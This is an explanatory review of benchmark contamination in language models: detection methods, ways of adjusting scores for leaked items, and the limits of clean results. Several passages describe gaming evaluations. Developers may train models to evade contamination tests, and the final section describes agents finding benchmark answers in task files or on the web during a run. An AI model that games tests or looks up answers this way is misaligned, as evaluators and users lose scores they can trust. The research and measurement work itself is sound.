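According to *DVD* (2026), text-matching tests tend to miss reworded items, and perplexity tests are much weaker on them. *TRACER* (2026) adds that tests without access to the training data often struggle to distinguish contamination from ordinary generalization.

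### When methods disagree about the same model

*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) compared five methods on four models and eight benchmarks and found little agreement among the methods. On the GSM8K test set, Claude 3 Sonnet picked the original wording of an item over reworded versions 91% of the time, which suggests exposure. But it identified which of four items came next in the dataset only 16% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing, and it completed none of the ten items in a partial-prompt test.

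These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because a model might recognise a sentence that it cannot recite. Samuel and colleagues also acknowledge that the altered sentences in the rewording quiz often sound less natural than the originals. A model can therefore sometimes find the original by choosing the most fluent option.

Other disagreements came from applying different match rules to the same replies. Samuel and colleagues used Golchin and Surdeanu's completion prompts on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. For the training portion, GPT-4 completed one of ten items exactly, which is enough to count as contaminated under their judge-based rule, but their word-overlap rule did not indicate contamination (p = 0.47). For the test portion, the overlap rule indicated contamination (p = 0.03), but the judge found no exact or near-exact matches. Neither positive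 result is strong, because one depends on a single completion and the other is one of 13 p-values for GPT-4.

A model with known contamination provides a better check. Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on benchmark items after replacing the original answers with step-by-step reasoning. None of the five methods reliably detected the contamination. However, the researchers ran a reduced version of the order test, with only 100 items and 25 shuffles, so a full version might have done better.

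Results from 2025 and 2026 show that the disagreement extends to newer models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* compares methods on a model deliberately contaminated through fine-tuning and then trained with reinforcement learning. After 64 steps of reinforcement learning, the average AUC across six benchmarks was 50% for a method that compares each item with slightly altered versions, 55% for partial-prompt completion and 57% for a method that checks how similar a model's repeated answers are. A method that compares the model's probabilities with those of a second model reached 88%, but it requires a suitable second model that has not seen the items.

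The method based on similar answers also did poorly in *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026), a study of small models deliberately contaminated with GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH. It performed at chance in most conditions, even where simpler tests based on token probabilities detected the contamination. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to today's much larger leading models.

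Tests can disagree on tables of data as well as on questions. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports signs that larger models had been exposed to Titanic, a well-known dataset about the ship's passengers. On an older test, which requires models to reconstruct whole rows, the models got almost none right. Someone who used only the older test would probably have concluded that the models had not seen the dataset.

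### What a fixed test can and cannot standardise

A creator-supplied test would remove the differences caused by testers' choices. For Terminal-Bench, the creators could specify whether to watch the model solve tasks or ask for its instructions, and give every judge the same list of hidden rules. They could also run the test on a model that has never seen the benchmark, to learn how often a sensible guess matches a hidden rule.

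They would also need to use the same version of the benchmark. According to Terminal-Bench, version 4.0 repairs some tasks and removes others that had become saturated, meaning too easy to separate leading models. Models may have known the removed tasks from training, and a repaired task may no longer enforce a rule that a model learned from the old one. The leak rate could therefore change between versions even if the model and the tester stayed the same.

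Differences between models would remain, and they can be large. Suppose that two models have both memorized 40% of a benchmark. Model A answers 95% of the prompts and, when it answers, recites 60% of the items it has memorized. Model B answers 20% and recites 30%. If there are no false matches and refusals are unrelated to memory, their leak rates are

A: 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 23%

B: 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 2.4%.

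The same prompt and match rule make A look almost ten times as contaminated as B, although they remember equally many items.

Reporting refusals separately would remove part of the difference. Among the prompts that each model answered, the leak rates are 24% and 12%. This correction fails if a model is more likely to refuse items it recognises, and it helps little when a model refuses almost every prompt, as in the KMMMU test. Terminal-Bench has a similar problem. Its creators say refusals are among the main remaining causes of failed runs in version 4.0, and a model that refuses a task produces no reasoning about hidden rules.

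The rest of the difference comes from how readily each model recites its training text, which is harder to measure. Benchmark creators could add a positive control, such as passages from old speeches or common software licences that appear many times in nearly every model's training data. If A completes 90% of these passages and B completes 30%, a low leak rate is much weaker evidence that B is clean than the same rate would be for A. The control would show which clean results deserve little confidence, but it would not give an exact correction, because a developer may have trained a model to avoid long quotations but not short test questions.

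Even with a common procedure, some tests could not be run on every model because they need more access than some developers give. Samuel and colleagues could not run their two probability-based tests on GPT-4 or Claude 3. The listing test on Terminal-Bench requires a tester to write the beginning of the model's reasoning, which the developer of a closed model may not allow. Benchmark creators who choose a test that needs such access will have no results for some of the most widely used models, but a test that needs only text replies leaves out the more sensitive evidence available for open models.

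Creators could supply a text-only test for every model and a probability-based test for those that allow it. Running both on the open models would show how much contamination the text-only test tends to miss. For example, if the probability-based test found exposure in ten open models and the text-only test found it in only three of them, a clean text-only result for a closed model would be weak evidence that the model was uncontaminated.

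## How should a score change when a test finds leaked items?

A tester who finds leaked items can mark them wrong, leave them out, add a warning to the published score or advise people to stop using the benchmark. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions. In a November 2026 comparison of four models, marking the leaked items wrong moved the top model to last place, while leaving them out kept it first.

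### Leaks in four base models

The top model was ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which Baidu released as a starting point for other people's training experiments. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes it as "a clean research baseline". "Clean" here means that the model has had no training after pretraining, not that its pretraining data was free of test items.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. The 20 benchmarks cover commonsense knowledge, reasoning, code, mathematics and science. The researchers scored the models in ordinary runs and looked for leaks in separate runs. In the leak runs, each model kept writing after its answer until it reached a limit of 256 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then compared the extra text with the rest of the test set, ignoring the current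 question and the solved examples in the prompt.

The strict match rule required the full question, the reference answer, and any answer options or accompanying passage. It ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not allow paraphrases. For code, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different program that worked did not count. GSM8K was easier to match because the final number was enough for the answer. The table shows the leak rates on six of the benchmarks.

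| Benchmark | ERNIE | MiMo | Hy3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MBPP (code) | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU (exams) | 6.9% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% |

ERNIE often reproduced items in the order of the test file. After answering one OpenBookQA question, it wrote out the next 15, and 14 of them matched the file completely.

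The researchers also tried two looser rules. One required the model to reproduce only the question, which raised ERNIE's leak rate from 34.6% to 44.6% on GPQA and from 9.2% to 25.4% on MBPP. The other required the question and its options or example tests, but no answer, and gave rates of 37.9% on GPQA and 14.0% on MBPP. DeepSeek's rate on HumanEval rose from 9.1% to 22.0% under either rule. ERNIE's rate on GSM8K barely changed, which means that when it reproduced a problem, it nearly always gave the right final number too.

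### Marking leaked items wrong

To adjust the scores, the researchers gave every leaked item zero credit and kept the number of items the same. They call the result the Anti-Hack score:

A = (number of items both correct and not leaked) / (number of all items).

If a benchmark gives partial credit, the numerator is the total credit earned on unleaked items. The averages over the 20 benchmarks changed as follows.

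| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 85.17 | 68.55 | −16.62 |
| MiMo | 80.01 | 75.03 | −4.98 |
| Hy3 | 79.86 | 78.55 | −1.31 |
| DeepSeek | 77.95 | 76.48 | −1.47 |

ERNIE falls from first to last of the four models, and Hy3 takes the lead. The two looser match rules give the same order, though they lower ERNIE's average further, to 62.94 and 60.93.

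Most of the losses come from a few benchmarks. HumanEval, OpenBookQA, GSM8K and GPQA account for about 85% of ERNIE's loss, and HumanEval alone accounts for nearly three quarters of MiMo's. Every benchmark has equal weight in the average, so HumanEval's 164 problems count as much as the 26,529 questions in SuperGPQA, a science benchmark.

Some deductions are hard to justify. The matches on WinoGrande's twin sentences are not evidence of a leak, but the Anti-Hack scores count them as wrong. This lowers each model's WinoGrande score by about 10 to 13 points and accounts for over a third of the total loss for both DeepSeek and Hy3. Without these deductions, each would lose less than one point on average.

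The strict match rule also distorts scores in another way. HumanEval and HumanEval+ have the same questions but different reference solutions, so ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 3.66 on HumanEval and 78.66 on HumanEval+. If only the question has to match, the HumanEval+ score falls by 77 points to 1.22, even though the model is unchanged.

### What zero credit assumes

Zero credit is appropriate if the model would have failed every leaked item without the leak. The published numbers make that very unlikely. If L is the leak rate and u is the model's accuracy on the unleaked items, then A = (1 − L)u, so

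u = A / (1 − L).

On GSM8K, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 17.21% and its leak rate is 80.1%, which gives

u = 0.1721 / (1 − 0.801) ≈ 86%.

ERNIE solved about 227 of the 263 problems that it did not recite, or 86%. Its original score on the full test was 91.21%, which suggests that the leak added about five points. Its Anti-Hack score, however, is 74 points lower than the original. Even if ERNIE could solve every problem, its adjusted score could not exceed 19.9%, because the adjustment gives no marks for the 80.1% of problems that it recited.

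The same calculation gives ERNIE's accuracy on the leaked items, which is the original score minus the Anti-Hack score, divided by the leak rate.

| Benchmark | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on unleaked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76% | 50% |
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% (six items) |

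The clearest sign of inflation is on GPQA. ERNIE's original score is eight points above the best of the other three models, but it scores about 50% on the questions it did not recite, roughly level with the others. On OpenBookQA, the leak seems to have made little difference, yet the Anti-Hack score is more than 84 points lower than the original. Giving zero credit for recited questions therefore penalises exposure rather than measuring inflation.

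Accuracy on the items the test didn't flag may be inflated too, because some of them may have leaked undetected. ERNIE recited long runs of items in file order, so its training data probably contained whole test files, including the items it failed to reproduce exactly. If exposure helped on those items too, 86% overestimates what the model could do without the leak, and the true inflation on GSM8K is more than five points.

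The other reason is that the leaked items are not a random sample. Short questions are easier to reproduce word for word, and they may also be easier to solve. In that case, a clean model would also do better on the leaked group, and part of the gap between 92% and 86% would not come from the leak. A tester could check this by scoring a model with few leaks, such as DeepSeek, on the same two groups. If DeepSeek also did six points better on the problems that ERNIE recited, the gap would be due to difficulty.

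Each way of adjusting a score amounts to a guess, x, about how the model would have done on the leaked items if it had never seen them:

adjusted score = (1 − L)u + Lx.

Setting x = 0 gives the Anti-Hack score, setting x = u gives the score without the leaked items, and setting x to the model's actual accuracy on the leaked items gives the original score. For ERNIE on GSM8K, x = u is much more plausible than x = 0, since DeepSeek and Hy3 solve about 85% of all the problems and have few detected leaks. But neither assumption is based on measuring how the leak affected accuracy.

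### Measuring inflation directly

Schaeffer and colleagues measured score inflation by comparing contaminated models with clean ones. Scores on MATH barely changed with up to ten copies of the test set in the training data, but rose sharply at around 100. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text.

These models could solve almost no MATH problems without the leak, so nearly all of their score was inflation. A leak can raise a strong model's score less. If the model can already solve 86% of a benchmark, a leak can add at most 14 points. This may be why ERNIE's leaks seem to have helped much more on GPQA than on OpenBookQA, which is easy for it.

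Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the reference solutions. By this measure, a single copy had a large effect. Almost all the contaminated models predicted the solutions better than a clean model could with unlimited computing power, according to the researchers' extrapolation from small models. A sensitive test based on token probabilities could therefore correctly detect that a model had seen MATH even if the model solved hardly any more problems as a result, and giving zero credit would then remove marks that the leak had not added.

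Inflation also depends on how the tester samples the answers. To recite a solution, a model has to sample the memorized token at every step, and raising the temperature makes it more likely to sample a different one. If the model has a 99% chance of sampling the memorized token each time, it will complete a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. But the chance varies along the solution, and in heavily contaminated models it rises quickly enough that they can still recite long solutions.

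In the experiments, scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. With 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40, back to the level of the uncontaminated models. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum". But it would be a crude way to adjust a published score, because models with little or no contamination also lost about half their score at temperature 1. The ERNIE comparison used temperatures of 0 and 0.2, which should preserve gains from memorization.

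Later training also changes how contamination affects a score. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. Models that had been trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set became better at predicting its solutions, while those trained on more than ten became worse, probably because they forgot some of what they had memorized. If researchers compare training methods on a contaminated base model, a method that teaches real mathematics could therefore appear harmful because it also erases memorized answers. Testers also can't apply an adjustment calculated for a base model to the chatbots and agents built from it.

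The numbers of copies in these experiments should not serve as thresholds for today's models. Baidu trained ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which has 280 billion parameters, on 33.5 trillion tokens, about 5,000 times as many as the largest model in the experiments was trained on. A hundred copies of a test set would be a tiny share of that text, but large models memorize more from each copy. The experiments covered only one benchmark, and results may differ for code or multiple-choice questions.

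### Leaving leaked items out

Leaving out each model's leaked items gives averages of about 84% for ERNIE, 80% for both MiMo and Hy3, and 78% for DeepSeek. ERNIE is first again, only one point below its original average. False positives also distort scores less under this adjustment. On WinoGrande, giving zero credit for matched items lowers DeepSeek's score from 84% to 74%, while leaving them out keeps it at about 84%, because DeepSeek did about as well on them as on the rest.

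If a tester removes only the items that each model recited, the models are scored on different sets of questions. ERNIE's 50% on GPQA comes from 293 questions, and DeepSeek's 51% from all 448. If the 293 are harder than average, ERNIE's score understates its ability. To compare the models fairly, a tester has to remove the same items for all of them, including models that did not recite those items. For GPQA, this would mean scoring all four models on the 293 questions that none of them recited.

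A shared set of items keeps scores comparable across models, but the set can become very small. On HumanEval, at most six problems would remain. ERNIE solved all six, but a model that solves only 61% of such problems would also get all six right about 5% of the time. Cutting GSM8K from 1,319 problems to 263 raises the standard error of ERNIE's score from 0.8 to 2.1 points, so differences of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance.

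Testing each new model may also reveal different leaked items and shrink the set further. The scores of older models would then change even though nobody had run them again. Maintainers can limit these changes by removing items in batches and giving each new set a version number. Terminal-Bench already handles repaired and removed tasks this way, though not because of leaks. Maintainers can recalculate older scores without rerunning the models only if they kept each model's result on every item.

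Publishing the original and adjusted scores together avoids some of these difficulties. Readers can compare the original score with those in older papers and use the adjusted one to see how much depends on the leaked items. If the leak rate is also published, they can work out the accuracy on leaked and unleaked items and choose a different adjustment. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* published all three numbers, so its own results can be used to argue against zero credit. Publishing both scores doesn't settle which model should rank first, though, and a leaderboard still has to be sorted by one of them.

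### Adding a note

Sometimes nobody has a list of leaked items, as in the case described in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, a launch announcement from July 2026. Cursor makes a code editor and trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. It also runs CursorBench, which tests coding agents on tasks from real sessions in its editor. In a footnote, the company disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, but the exact effect was unclear. Cursor left the benchmark out of the launch results and removed the snapshot from the training data for future models.

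Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 3.2 lists Grok 4.5 in seventh place, with a score of 66.7% at its high reasoning setting. The entry has an asterisk, and a note under the table repeats the disclosure. This is more honest than publishing the score alone, and an outside tester could hardly have obtained the information in the note. Asking Grok 4.5 to recite the benchmark's tasks might have revealed nothing, because the leak involved the company's code and not necessarily the tasks.

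However, readers cannot use the note to correct the score. Grok 4.5 is level with one setting of Claude Opus 5, and many other models are close behind. Its correct position would be seventh if the snapshot had added nothing, and 16th if it had added five points at every setting. The note gives readers reason to distrust comparisons between Grok 4.5 and the other models, but doesn't affect comparisons among the others.

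A note about leaked items also has to stay attached to the score. Epoch AI takes its CursorBench results from Cursor's public leaderboard and exports them with the score, reasoning level, cost, token use and number of steps. Anyone who plots only the scores from that file will lose a warning written under the original table. A separate column marking affected scores would be harder to overlook.

### Moving to a new version or benchmark

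The most drastic response is to stop using the benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This prevents new misleading scores, but it also breaks the series of comparable scores. A new version of a benchmark can also break it. CursorBench 4.0 introduced longer tasks, and Cursor reports 46.6% for Opus 5 at its maximum setting, compared with 70.0% on version 3.2. A reader who saw the two numbers without their version labels could easily and wrongly conclude that the model had become worse.

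A tester can relate scores on the two versions by using models tested on both. Opus 5 at its high setting scored 66.7% on version 3.2 and 44.7% on version 4.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting scored 67.2% and 41.7%. A model that scored 66.7% on the old version without help from leaked items would therefore be expected to score in the low to mid-40s on the new one. With more models, a tester could fit a curve relating the two versions' scores, as ConStat does for old and new questions, and estimate how far a suspect score is from it.

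The version 4.0 leaderboard does not list Grok 4.5, an obvious candidate for this check. Grok 4.5 tied with Opus 5 on the old version, but its successor, Grok 4.6, scored 40.4% on version 4.0 at the high setting, about four points below Opus 5 at the same setting. This result is consistent with an inflated score for Grok 4.5, but also with Grok models being weaker at the longer tasks. Retesting Grok 4.5 would give better evidence, although the snapshot might also help it with some of the new tasks.

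Comparisons over time also require the same scoring code. While measuring the effect of leaks on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a bug made a widely used evaluation library accept only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions as correct. They worked with the library's developers to fix it. A model's MATH score could therefore have risen by many points between two versions of the library, even if the model, the items and the leaks stayed the same.

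## Can a published test be gamed, and what does it miss?

Every adjusted score depends on a list of leaked items, and that list can be no more accurate than the test that produced it. If creators publish their test, a developer could train a model to pass it while keeping the points gained from a leak. A model that passes without being trained to can still have a misleading score, because a test for recited items can detect only one of several causes.

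### Training a model to pass

A developer could game a published test by training a model to refuse the benchmark's published prompts or to complete the items wrongly. The leak rate would fall to zero, but the benchmark score would stay the same. No published experiment seems to have tried this against a creator's own test, but several experiments show that a model can stop reciting text without becoming less capable.

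In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 200 tokens of book passages and counted how often the next 50 tokens largely matched the original. Llama 3.1 8B recited 16.0% of the passages. Tulu 3, an assistant built from that model through ordinary instruction training, recited 1.2%. The training reduced recitation as a side effect, while raising the average score on MMLU, GSM8K and a set of reasoning tasks from 61.8 to 73.9.

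Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Tulu 3 to recite or paraphrase depending on its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. It recited 16.1% of web passages when the prompt permitted copying and 7.6% when it did not, while its average on the knowledge and reasoning tests stayed between 72 and 73. Outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's system prompt, so they would not know which rate they were measuring.

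The developers of Apertus, a family of open models, trained them not to recite their training data. According to *Apertus* (2025), the 70-billion-parameter model continued passages from books it had seen up to 128 times no more accurately than passages it had never seen. Developers have good reasons for this, such as copyright and privacy, but a recitation test would reveal very little about which benchmarks such a model had seen.

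These results come from books rather than test items, so they don't show whether a gain on a benchmark would survive. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* has better evidence on that. Reinforcement learning on clean data cut the AUC of one probability-based test on a contaminated model from 75% to 61%, where 50% is chance. The model still averaged 45.6% across six benchmarks, five points more than a clean copy that had also undergone reinforcement learning. The gap was almost nine points before reinforcement learning, so the training removed part of the gain as well as much of the evidence of contamination.

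In other experiments in the same paper, models were contaminated last, after they could already reason well. Their average scores rose by about 3 to 12 points, but partial-prompt completion barely distinguished seen items from unseen ones, with AUCs of 50% to 57%.

A developer may not keep the gain, however. Schaeffer and colleagues found that longer training on fresh data shrank the advantage from leaked items. Deliberately removing memorized text may also make the model less capable. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares ways of doing this for Python functions in OLMo 3 32B. Every method that worked lowered a combined measure of usefulness, though the best kept more than 90% of it. A developer competing for first place might not accept even that loss. Accidental concealment is probably more common. Ordinary training after pretraining can suppress recitation,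 so a low leak rate from a finished assistant is weak evidence against contamination even if nobody has cheated.

### Can creators make a test harder to game?

Creators could publish how a test works but withhold some of its prompts and control items. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues review economic models in which an evaluator sets criteria and another party adapts to them. Most of these models support using some secrecy or randomness against gaming. In one, the evaluator announces two possible weightings of the criteria and chooses between them at random, so the other party has to spread its effort across all the criteria.

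How well withholding items from a contamination test would work depends on how narrowly a developer has trained the model not to recite. Chen and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B forget a set of books, which cut its recitation of those books from 15.6% to zero but its recitation of web text only from 33.4% to 28.3%. Withheld items could expose a model like this. Their own method trained only on web text, yet cut recitation of the books to 1.6%. Withholding items won't help much against a model that has learned not to recite anything.

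Another response is to rotate versions of the benchmark, so that the questions no longer match what a model memorized. An easy way is to rewrite the old items automatically. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 such strategies, including synonyms, translation, extra wrong options and new questions modelled on the old ones. They took ten models that had passed three contamination tests and deliberately contaminated them with five benchmarks.

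Sun and colleagues judged each strategy by two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after it has trained on the originals. No strategy significantly improved resistance on all five benchmarks compared with leaving the questions unchanged, and none did well on both measures. Some strategies may still help on particular benchmarks, but a creator can't assume that rewriting a benchmark removes the effect of contamination.

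Writing new items from scratch works better but costs much more. Sun and colleagues report that GPQA's 448 questions cost over $120,000, or about $270 each.

Tests based on scores are harder to game than tests based on recitation, because a model that refuses to answer loses marks. This applies to tests that randomise answers and to tests that compare old and new items, if the new items really are new. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, compared clean models with models trained on reworded benchmark items. Llama 3.1 8B gained about nine points on the original items and kept almost the same lead on another reworded version. A tester comparing those two scores would have seen no sign of contamination.

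A recitation prompt is therefore too easy to defeat for a benchmark creator to rely on it alone. It is still worth publishing because it takes little effort and many models, such as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, clearly fail it.

### How much is a clean result worth?

A clean result is evidence against exposure only if exposure would probably have produced a different result. Let d be the detection rate, the share of exposed items that a test flags, and f the false positive rate. The probability of a clean result is 1 − d for an exposed item and 1 − f for an unexposed one. By Bayes' rule,

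odds of exposure after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f).

Dekoninck and colleagues' experiments on evasion provide real values for d. They ran seven detection methods on Llama 3.1 8B, each set to a 5% false positive rate. When the model had trained on items five times in their original wording, the best method detected 39.6% of them. When it had trained on reworded items instead, the best method detected 7.5%, and the other six detected between 4.1% and 5.4%, about the rate expected by chance. Yet across five models, training on the reworded items raised accuracy on the originals by an average of 13 percentage points.

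If a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an item was in the training data, a clean result from a test with a 7.5% detection rate lowers that chance only to 49%, because it multiplies the odds of exposure by 0.925/0.95 ≈ 0.97. The table compares this with the rate for the original wording and with a hypothetical test that detects 95% of exposed items.

| Detection rate | Probability of exposure after a clean result | Probability of exposure after a positive result |
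|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 49% | 60% |
| 39.6% | 39% | 89% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

The middle row shows why a clean result is easy to overrate. When a test detects 40% of exposed items, a flag is strong evidence that an item was exposed, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that it wasn't.

A tester who checks a whole benchmark can do better, because weak signals from many items add up. With 500 items, the test in the first row would flag 25 on average if none were exposed and 37.5 if all were. If the tester classifies a model as exposed when at least 34 items are flagged, and the items are independent, about 5% of clean models and 75% of exposed ones will be classified as exposed. If the probability of exposure was 50% before the test, passing lowers it to about 21%.

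This gain depends on knowing the false positive rate very precisely. If the rate were 6% instead of 5%, about a quarter of clean models would be flagged as contaminated. Adding up signals also can't make the other six methods useful, because they flag reworded items hardly more often than clean ones.

The chance of exposure after a pass also depends on the chance assumed before the test. If a benchmark has been public for years and the tester puts the chance of exposure at 90%, passing the same 500-item test lowers it only to about 70%. A report that a model passed the creators' test is therefore of little use unless it also gives the test's detection rate.

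A clean result can also go out of date, because the advantage from a leak can fade and then return with further training. This happened in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments. With supervised fine-tuning, the gain on the leaked mathematics benchmark exceeded the gain on a related one by more in larger models. Their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for much larger ones.

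### Reworded copies in the training data

Training data can contain a benchmark item in other words even when nobody reworded it deliberately. Two people can write the same programming exercise independently, and a company that generates training data with a language model may produce thousands of variations on familiar problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a text with the same meaning as a test item a semantic duplicate. They searched for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few capable models whose developers publish that data.

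The researchers converted benchmark items and training texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and searched for the closest pairs. They searched all of the data for the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, then used a language model to classify whether the closest matches were duplicates. This identified at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 77.5% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

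The CodeForces figure depends on how often the judge was wrong. It checked up to 100 matches per problem, and if it wrongly accepted 1% of them, it would find a false duplicate for 63% of problems that had none. When Spiesberger and colleagues counted only the closest matches, which gave the judge far fewer chances to err, the figure fell to 28.4%. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the matches sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates. However, the search skipped most of the pretraining data, so it must have missed some duplicates.

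The search also found ordinary leaks. At least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the leaked puzzles. Their explanation is plausible but not certain, because the score had risen by ten points in the previous stage, when the training data contained no duplicates.

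To find out whether training on duplicates raises scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, with worked solutions from a stronger model, then tested it on both halves. For MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries, each duplicate is a new story with the same underlying clues. The ranges in the table cover different ways of rewording the items.

| Benchmark | Score before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Reworded copies: trained half | Reworded copies: other half |
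|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |

On MuSR, training on reworded copies helped as much as training on exact ones, and it helped equally on mysteries that the model had not trained on. The model's score on True Detective, another mystery benchmark, hardly changed, so it had learned how MuSR mysteries work rather than how to solve mysteries in general. On ZebraLogic, reworded copies did not help, and one kind made the model worse. With MBPP, the reworded copies also raised the score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of what the model learned was probably real programming skill.

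These experiments exposed models to far more benchmark material than they would normally get. In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR items, four for each mystery in one half of the benchmark, to match the density they had found for MBPP. This model scored 66.4% on that half, while a model trained only on ordinary examples scored 50.0% on the full benchmark. (The paper reports a 12-point gain, but these scores differ by 16.4.) The gain on the other half was 4.4 points, which could easily be chance with only 125 mysteries. In a repeat of the experiment, a Qwen model gained 12 points on the trained half and none on the other.

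Recitation prompts tend to miss this kind of exposure, and a canary would miss it too if the copies came from somewhere else. A more tolerant match rule might help with code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* partly measures memorization by how similarly two programs behave when run. But a model can also write a program that behaves correctly through skill, so a benchmark creator would need good control items to tell skill from memorization. The direct remedy is to search the training data by meaning, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, but for most models only the developer can do that.

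### Practice on the same kind of task

A score can rise even if the training data contains no version of any test item. Developers may add exam-style questions to the pretraining data, or choose between data sources by how well the resulting models score on popular benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls such optimization "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from a leak, in which the test items themselves enter training.

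Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such practice affects comparisons. They evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention these methods. They modelled accuracy A as

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

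where C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with equal computing power. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then trained every model on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. After this training, θ was 0.5 points on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

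Two further experiments support this explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice to one of two copies of each larger old model. The practised copies led the others by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. Giving both groups further practice removed the gap. The second experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, which usually score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but they did when the same questions were presented with lettered options. If the newer models had simply memorized the questions and answers, it would be odd for their advantage to depend so much on the format.

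No recall prompt can detect whether a model has practised a type of task, and it is not clear that creators should treat such practice as a fault. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. A user who needs arithmetic done is better off with a model that has practised arithmetic. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their own work, that developers may reasonably aim to cover every common task in training instead of relying on models to generalize.

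Two models can both be free of leaked items and still have scores that are a poor guide to which has the better underlying ability, because one may have had more practice on similar tasks. The ordinary scores are still suitable for choosing a model to use as it is. Testing whether a new way of pretraining is better requires giving all the models equal practice first. This needs permission to fine-tune them, which rules out many commercial models. Benchmark creators can make an easier check possible by releasing the same items in two formats, since a lead that appears in only one format probably reflects familiarity with that format.

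### Answers found during the run

Agents can also find answers while taking the test, either in the files they are working on or in a copy of the benchmark on the web. Angulo and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model's training data. They also cite evidence that agents score lower on coding tasks when they can't see later versions of the code.

Anyone who has reviewed the transcripts can easily work out the size of the effect. If an agent finds the answers to a share s of the items, gets them all right, and would otherwise have solved a share a of them, its score rises by s(1 − a). For example, finding the answers to 5% of the items adds three percentage points if the agent would have solved 40% of those items unaided, which can easily change the order of leading models. The same agent might gain nothing a month later if the page with the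 answers has disappeared, so two honest testers could publish different scores for it.

No test released with the benchmark can rule out a model looking up answers during the evaluation. Creators can remove answers from the task files and recommend network isolation, but whoever runs the benchmark has to enforce the isolation and check the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues do not count an instruction not to look for answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the model complies.

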